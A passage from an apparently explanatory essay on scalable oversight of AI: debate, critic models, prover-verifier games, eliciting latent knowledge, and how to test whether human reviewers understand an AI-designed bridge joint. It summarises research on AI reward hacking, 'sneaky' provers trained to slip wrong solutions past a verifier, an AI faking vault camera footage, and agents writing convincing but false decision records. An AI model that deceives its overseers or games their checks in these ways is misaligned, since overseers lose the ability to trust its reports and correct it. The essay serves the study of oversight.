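| Questions about a hidden text, 2023 | AI systems | 78% | 80% |
| Claims about COVID-19, 2025 | AI systems | 63% before, 70% after | 61% before, 60% after |
| Little-known science and technology, 2026 | AI systems | 41% before, 58% after | 51% before, 49% after |

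The 16-point gain in the last row is statistically significant but somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. There were two possible answers, so people who changed their minds at random would also have moved from 41% towards 50%. Even after the debate, judges were wrong about four times in ten, which is far too often for approving a bridge design. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

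Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had read to a related question. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed might read a debate about US policy on them in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Participants got 58% of such questions right, which was not significantly better than guessing. A clearly higher score would have suggested something closer to understanding than a verdict on the debate does, although a person could answer the question about the accident just by having learned that the aircraft existed.

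Judges respond to style as well as substance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

### Critics for weaker models

People are too slow to judge every answer an AI system produces in training, so developers often use a weaker model as the judge. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when such judges read debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

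*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) partly explains when a critic helps a weaker judge. In the study, strong models solved programming and logic problems and weaker models judged the solutions, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was not clearly better, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them.

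Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a reviewer could easily apply this one. A criticism such as "this function fails when two trucks are at position 40" is much more useful to an engineer who runs the function with that input than to one who only notes that the critic disagrees. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may give most of the benefit with less work.

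Training a model on human approval can raise approval more than correctness, and the same can happen when another model does the judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts. As training went on, the judge approved more of the answers, but fewer of them were correct. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each answer, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

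Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing at length. They also found that a critic was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the truth, even when they rewarded it for that. Their judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so a correct answer with bad reasoning could pass. Judging only the answer is enough for a training signal, but a reviewer learns little from it about whether the same reasoning would work on the next problem.

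### Solutions written for a checker

A system could also write solutions that a reader can check without a critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to do this on grade-school mathematics, after noticing that a model trained only to get answers right wrote solutions that people found hard to evaluate in limited time.

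The method alternates between two kinds of training. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then practises two roles. It earns a reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution in the helpful role or an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats. Over successive rounds, people working under time limits became better at judging the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the training game. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

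*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' model, which was trained to write readable solutions, got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee avoided it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver alone scored 57.0% and the pair scored 56.9%, while a single model trained to be both correct and checkable scored 22.3%.

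Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They note that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. So the tax may be avoidable, but nobody has yet shown that the solutions would still be easier for people to check.

Readable solutions are more likely to produce understanding than a debate about one step, because the reader sees the whole derivation. Someone who follows a correct, readable solution to a school problem may well see why the answer is right. But the training rewards only solutions that lead the verifier to the right verdict. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reasoned, and consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high. In Kim and Lee's version, the person reads a different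 solution from the one that produced the answer.

### Explanations that raise approval

People often accept an explanation without checking it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and co-authors in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Sunnie Kim and co-authors found the same pattern with language models in 2025.

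A made-up example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose a system produces 100 designs, of which 80 are good. Without explanations, a reviewer approves 56 of the good designs and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones, making 68 correct decisions. With explanations, the reviewer approves 68 good designs but rejects only 9 bad ones, making 77 correct decisions. The reviewer seems to have improved, but now approves 11 bad designs instead of 8. Approving every design unread would have produced 80 correct decisions.

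People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had something they could check for themselves. In Kim and co-authors' study, this was a source to consult or a noticeable inconsistency in the explanation. A 2023 study by Valerie Chen and co-authors, which Lumbroso also describes, compared two kinds of explanation. Showing people how much each feature had influenced the system's answer made them more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Examples that they could compare with the case in front of them improved their decisions.

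Lumbroso proposes that an AI system should state, for every important choice it makes, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. For instance, an agent that merges two versions of a file might report that it kept the newer one because the older one referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. A reviewer can look for that reference. The agent might invent the condition, but a check could reveal that it is false, whereas "I kept the newer version" gives the reviewer nothing to test.

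The proposal also includes a test in which a second reader uses the record to predict what the agent would do in different circumstances. A reader who can predict this correctly has some understanding of why the agent acted as it did. The evidence that the approach works is weak so far, since it comes mostly from projects Lumbroso ran and reported without a comparison group.

### Overrated understanding

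A reviewer who has read a good explanation may also believe that they understand the design when they do not. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets, and then tried to explain in detail how the devices work. Their ratings fell after they tried. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

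Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools make scientists more vulnerable to believing they understand more about the world than they do. People normally rely on what others in their community know, which works well if they can judge whom to trust. Messeri and Crockett think this illusion may arise when scientists treat an AI tool as a collaborator. They argue from research on how people think and how they trust machines, not from an experiment on scientists who use AI, so how common the problem is remains uncertain. They do not expect more accurate tools to solve it, because people can also overestimate how well they understand a correct explanation.

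Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is an easy safeguard. An engineer who has to sketch how force travels through the joint without looking at the AI system's explanation will probably notice if they can't.

Debate would not protect the engineer against what Messeri and Crockett call the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those their AI tools can test. Similarly, two AI systems might argue for an hour about whether the rib protects the weld, and the engineer might be able to explain both sides afterward. If neither system mentioned that the rib hides the weld from inspectors, the engineer could easily take the length of the argument as a sign that it had covered everything.

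## What oversight should aim for: right verdicts or understanding

Even if that debate gave the engineer the right verdict about the rib, whether it succeeded depends on what oversight is for. Some AI safety researchers mainly want overseers to make correct decisions at a cost an organisation can afford. Others want overseers to learn whatever the AI system knows that is relevant to the decision, or to have testable reasons for the design.

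### Right verdicts at an affordable cost

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks the more central problem for scalable oversight is that an AI system takes too many actions for people to assess them all, even though they could assess any one of them given enough time. This is a more ordinary situation than the one people often use to motivate scalable oversight, in which the system's actions are too subtle for any human to understand. In the more ordinary situation, methods such as debate are useful mainly because they save human time.

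*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that agents already produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Suppose the highway agency's agents propose 200 software changes a week and its reviewers have 40 hours in total. An even split gives each change 12 minutes. The reviewers could instead spend five minutes on each of 180 changes and 75 minutes on each of the other 20.

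*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Reviewers would still have to know enough to pick the right 20 changes.

In the discussion under the post, Shlegeris says that reviewers must be able to tell how good the AI system's answer is, but don't have to know the best answer. To reject the faulty warning-sign function, for example, a reviewer needs to know that trucks can cross side by side, but not how to write a better function.

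An organisation can also measure how often verdicts are right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this for people fact-checking AI outputs. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone. An AI assistant further improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. A team that cared only about verdicts might therefore hide the assistant's explanations.

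The main difficulty is that scoring the verdicts requires knowing the right answers. Fact-checkers can get them, but the highway agency may have to wait thirty years to learn whether a weld lasts. Shlegeris also accepts that overseeing some actions would take more than a project's whole budget, though he doubts that early transformative AI systems will often take such actions. Even a correct verdict on the joint applies only to the joint as drawn, so it would no longer apply if someone added a drain hole.

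### What the AI system knows

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, also posed the problem of *informed oversight*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the principle behind it: people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always endorsed those outputs correctly. A less ambitious version, *amplified oversight*, aims for feedback on each output that is as good as a person would give if they understood all the system's reasons for it. The person giving the feedback doesn't need to understand those reasons.

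*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, explains why the overseer might need to know what the system knows. In its example, an AI system controls the many devices in a vault that holds a diamond. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake.

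To predict that footage correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somehow, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. Developers could add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions, and train it on cases where people are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the model has inferred into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage.

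| What happens | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief gives up and leaves | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fakes the footage | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

People can't reliably label cases like the last one, so training doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

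The owner who hears "no" can reject the plan without knowing how the thief would fake the footage. So eliciting latent knowledge would give the overseer a decisive fact, but wouldn't necessarily explain why the plan fails. The overseer also has to ask the right question. An honest system could answer every question about the rib's strength without mentioning inspectors, whereas informed oversight in the full sense would cover the inspectors too.

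One remedy is to teach people more so that they can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, help people learn new science. They think this could still fail because a model may pick up some facts from its training data with much less computation than people and their assistants would need to discover and explain them. For instance, a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does might need far more computation to train than a more powerful AlphaFold. The vault's system might then exploit a fact about transistors that nobody has learned.

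In 2021 they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest model. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, the model that does best in training predicts the engineer's labels, including the wrong ones. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, the model may learn either to judge the code or to predict the engineer.

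The theorem doesn't show how often such training would go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes one later attempt to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different method, which trains a model on judgments from weaker and stronger kinds of oversight in the hope that the model will then answer as an ideal evaluator would.

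Even an honest system's answers are limited by what it has learned. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the system's best guess, which may be false. If the system that designed the joint had never learned how road salt corrodes castings, its honest estimate of the joint's life would not account for salt. An engineer who knows steel bridges well might still think of it.

### Reasons that a second reader can test

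Lumbroso points out that an overseer who only has to approve or reject can do the job without understanding anything. Lumbroso proposes that an AI system state when it would have chosen differently, and describes a two-part test. A second reader, either a person or a model, sees only the record of a decision and predicts whether a change to the task would change the choice. Someone then gives the original task to the same model twice, once with the change and once without, and withholds the record both times. The prediction is right if the model's choices match it.

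In Lumbroso's example, a system has to keep users of a phone app logged in. It chooses digital tokens that the phone renews, rather than sessions that a server checks at every request. According to the record, it would choose sessions if a security review required the ability to log a user out at their next request, or if a website replaced the app.

| Change to the task | What a reader should predict |
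|---|---|
| Security review requires logout at the next request | The system switches to server sessions |
| The company adds a website but keeps the app | The choice becomes open again |
| The team has already built secure token renewal | The choice stays the same, with more confidence |
| The app gets a new colour scheme | The choice stays the same |

The website case is the most informative because the record doesn't list it, so the reader has to predict the result by extending the reason, which was that tokens suit phone apps. Changing the colour scheme is a control. If the model then switches, its choice may depend on something missing from the record, or the model may be erratic.

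Nobody has run the test yet. Lumbroso checked ten conditions from records in use. All ten described what it would cost to reverse the decision instead of what would cause a reversal, so a reader couldn't predict anything from them.

A more basic limit is that the test covers only the system's choices. An engineer might use a record to predict perfectly when an AI system would leave out the rib, even though the system is wrong about what the rib does. To vouch for the joint, the engineer has to predict how the joint itself will behave.

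### Two reviewers with the same verdict

Suppose two engineers, Holt and Marsh, both approve the cast joint, and the joint is sound. Their verdicts are equally good. The agency then shows each of them 20 altered versions and asks whether each would pass the fatigue requirement. One has a rib half as deep, another a thinner weld, and another a drain hole through the rib. Laboratory tests show that ten of the versions pass. Holt judges 11 of the 20 correctly, and Marsh judges 18 correctly.

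If someone answered by flipping a coin, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sets of answers. Of these, 190 have exactly 18 right, 20 have 19 right and one has all 20 right, so

P(18 or more) = (190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ ≈ 0.02%

By the same calculation, a reviewer who guessed would score 11 or more about 41% of the time. Holt's score is therefore no evidence that Holt understands anything about the joint, while Marsh's is very unlikely to be luck. Holt may still know something, since a reviewer who is normally right three times in four would score 11 or less about 4% of the time.

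Coin-flipping is a fair comparison because half of the versions pass. If 14 had failed, a reviewer who always answered "fail" would get 14 right, a score that coin-flipping reaches only about 6% of the time.

If contractors later proposed 20 changes like these, Holt would probably misjudge about nine and Marsh about two. The agency could simulate every change instead, but a reviewer like Holt might see no reason to simulate the drain hole.

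### Good predictions from a false model

Now suppose Marsh believes that the rib protects the weld just by adding metal, when in fact its shape matters because it diverts the force. Both explanations lead to the same prediction for most of the altered versions, since a shallower rib has less metal and also diverts less force. They lead to different predictions for two versions that keep all the metal but change its shape, and those are the two that Marsh got wrong.

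On a factive account, Marsh doesn't understand why the joint works. The score is only evidence of understanding, and here it is misleading, so an examiner should also ask why the joint works. Kvanvig's quasi-factive account leads to the same result because Marsh's false belief is the central one.

On a non-factive account, the examiner can't fail Marsh just because the model is false. But Elgin expects people to know where a useful falsehood stops working, and Marsh applied the model to two cases where it fails. If Marsh had marked those two cases as outside the model's range, Elgin could give Marsh much more credit. A factivist would then credit Marsh with knowing where the model works, but still not with knowing why the joint works.

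Chen and colleagues also describe accounts in which understanding consists only of what someone can do. On those accounts, Marsh's 18 could count as understanding no matter how Marsh arrived at it.

That is hard to accept as a rule for scoring, because the score depends so much on which questions the examiner chooses. With two versions that separate the explanations, Marsh gets 18. With ten, Marsh would get 10, no better than chance. Whichever account is right, the examiner should first list the plausible rival explanations, as Khalifa would advise, and then include plenty of versions that separate them.

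### Training to the test

Once a test decides who may approve designs, people will prepare for it. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) describes how evidence of understanding has already weakened for written work. A polished report used to be some evidence that its author understood the subject, but now an AI system may have written it. Shintani distinguishes what remains in the finished work from what remains in the person and, where learning matters, also asks for evidence that the person can explain the work or apply it elsewhere.

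Predictions about altered joints are evidence of that kind, but reviewers can train for them too. If the agency reuses its questions, or nearly always makes the rib thinner, reviewers will learn to answer "fail" without thinking about force.

AI systems may also learn to satisfy a test. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's idea of rewarding a system both for the overseer's approval and for an informative explanation. The two rewards conflict when a good explanation would reveal that the action is bad, which is when the overseer most needs one. Lumbroso accepts that an agent could learn to write convincing records that don't describe what it did. Choosing the changes after the agent has written the record makes this harder.

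The agency could test its reviewers on new changes drawn from contractors' actual requests, much as the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study faced new positions. A reviewer who trained until they could handle these changes would have learned most of what the agency wanted. The test would still miss any kind of change that neither the contractors nor the examiner had thought of.

### Giving up designs that work

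An overseer who insists on understanding will also turn down good designs. A laboratory that refused every protein it couldn't explain would have had none of the 354 binders from Anthropic's campaigns. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that people could avoid the problem of the vault by not using AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans. But they worry that such systems may be very effective, giving someone a strong incentive to build them anyway.

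How serious this loss is depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose 95 of every 100 unexplained designs work, and nobody can tell which. Refusing all of them is better only if one failure does more harm than 19 successes do good. That is almost certainly not the case for a protein that a laboratory can test and throw away. A bridge failure could easily do that much harm, and the agency can't find the bad joints beforehand with a quick test.

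No one understands everything about even a familiar design. The engineer who prefers a bolted plate couldn't predict the effect of every possible change to it. A sensible requirement would therefore cover only the questions whose answers could change the decision. The agency might also try the cast joint on a small footbridge that it can close and repair, to learn something about the joint before using it on a highway.

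### Understanding held by a team

The agency also doesn't need any one person to understand everything. Chen and colleagues accept that a group of people, or of people and AI systems, can understand something that no single member does. Their example is the question of whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

Suppose the agency's 20 questions include six about fatigue, six about the casting, four about inspection and four that combine these fields. A specialist in each field answers the questions in their own field correctly and guesses the rest. The fatigue and casting specialists can each expect about 13 right answers, and the inspection specialist about 12. If the team sends each single-field question to the right specialist and guesses the combined ones, it can expect 18, as many as Marsh.

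A team can easily miss questions that cross fields. The fatigue specialist knows which weld matters and the inspection specialist knows that inspectors have to see it, but neither will object to the rib unless they talk to each other. The agency therefore has to make someone responsible for these questions, and should test the specialists together as well as separately.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the view that nobody ever fully understands a large software system. Dykstra sets six conditions for making partial understanding accountable. Applied to the joint, they would require the agency's file to:

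- state which loads and dimensions the approval covers, and what it assumes
- include evidence that others can inspect
- name the person who answers for each part
- list what nobody knows, such as how the joint would behave under trams
- give people enough information to act, for example to close the bridge
- stay up to date when someone drills a hole or the traffic changes

These conditions would help the team find out which specialist to ask about the drain hole, and they would show where no specialist has an answer. But they don't measure how well anybody understands the joint, and a team could meet several of them with paperwork alone.

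Dykstra also argues that relying on an AI system differs from relying on a colleague. A colleague who signs off on the fatigue analysis can be questioned and disciplined, and will often admit to being unsure. Nobody is responsible for an AI system's approval unless the organisation makes someone responsible, and the system may sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds. If the only team member that knows about fatigue is the AI system that designed the joint, the team may still get 18 answers right. But the engineer who seals the drawing would have to answer for the fatigue analysis without a colleague who could check it.
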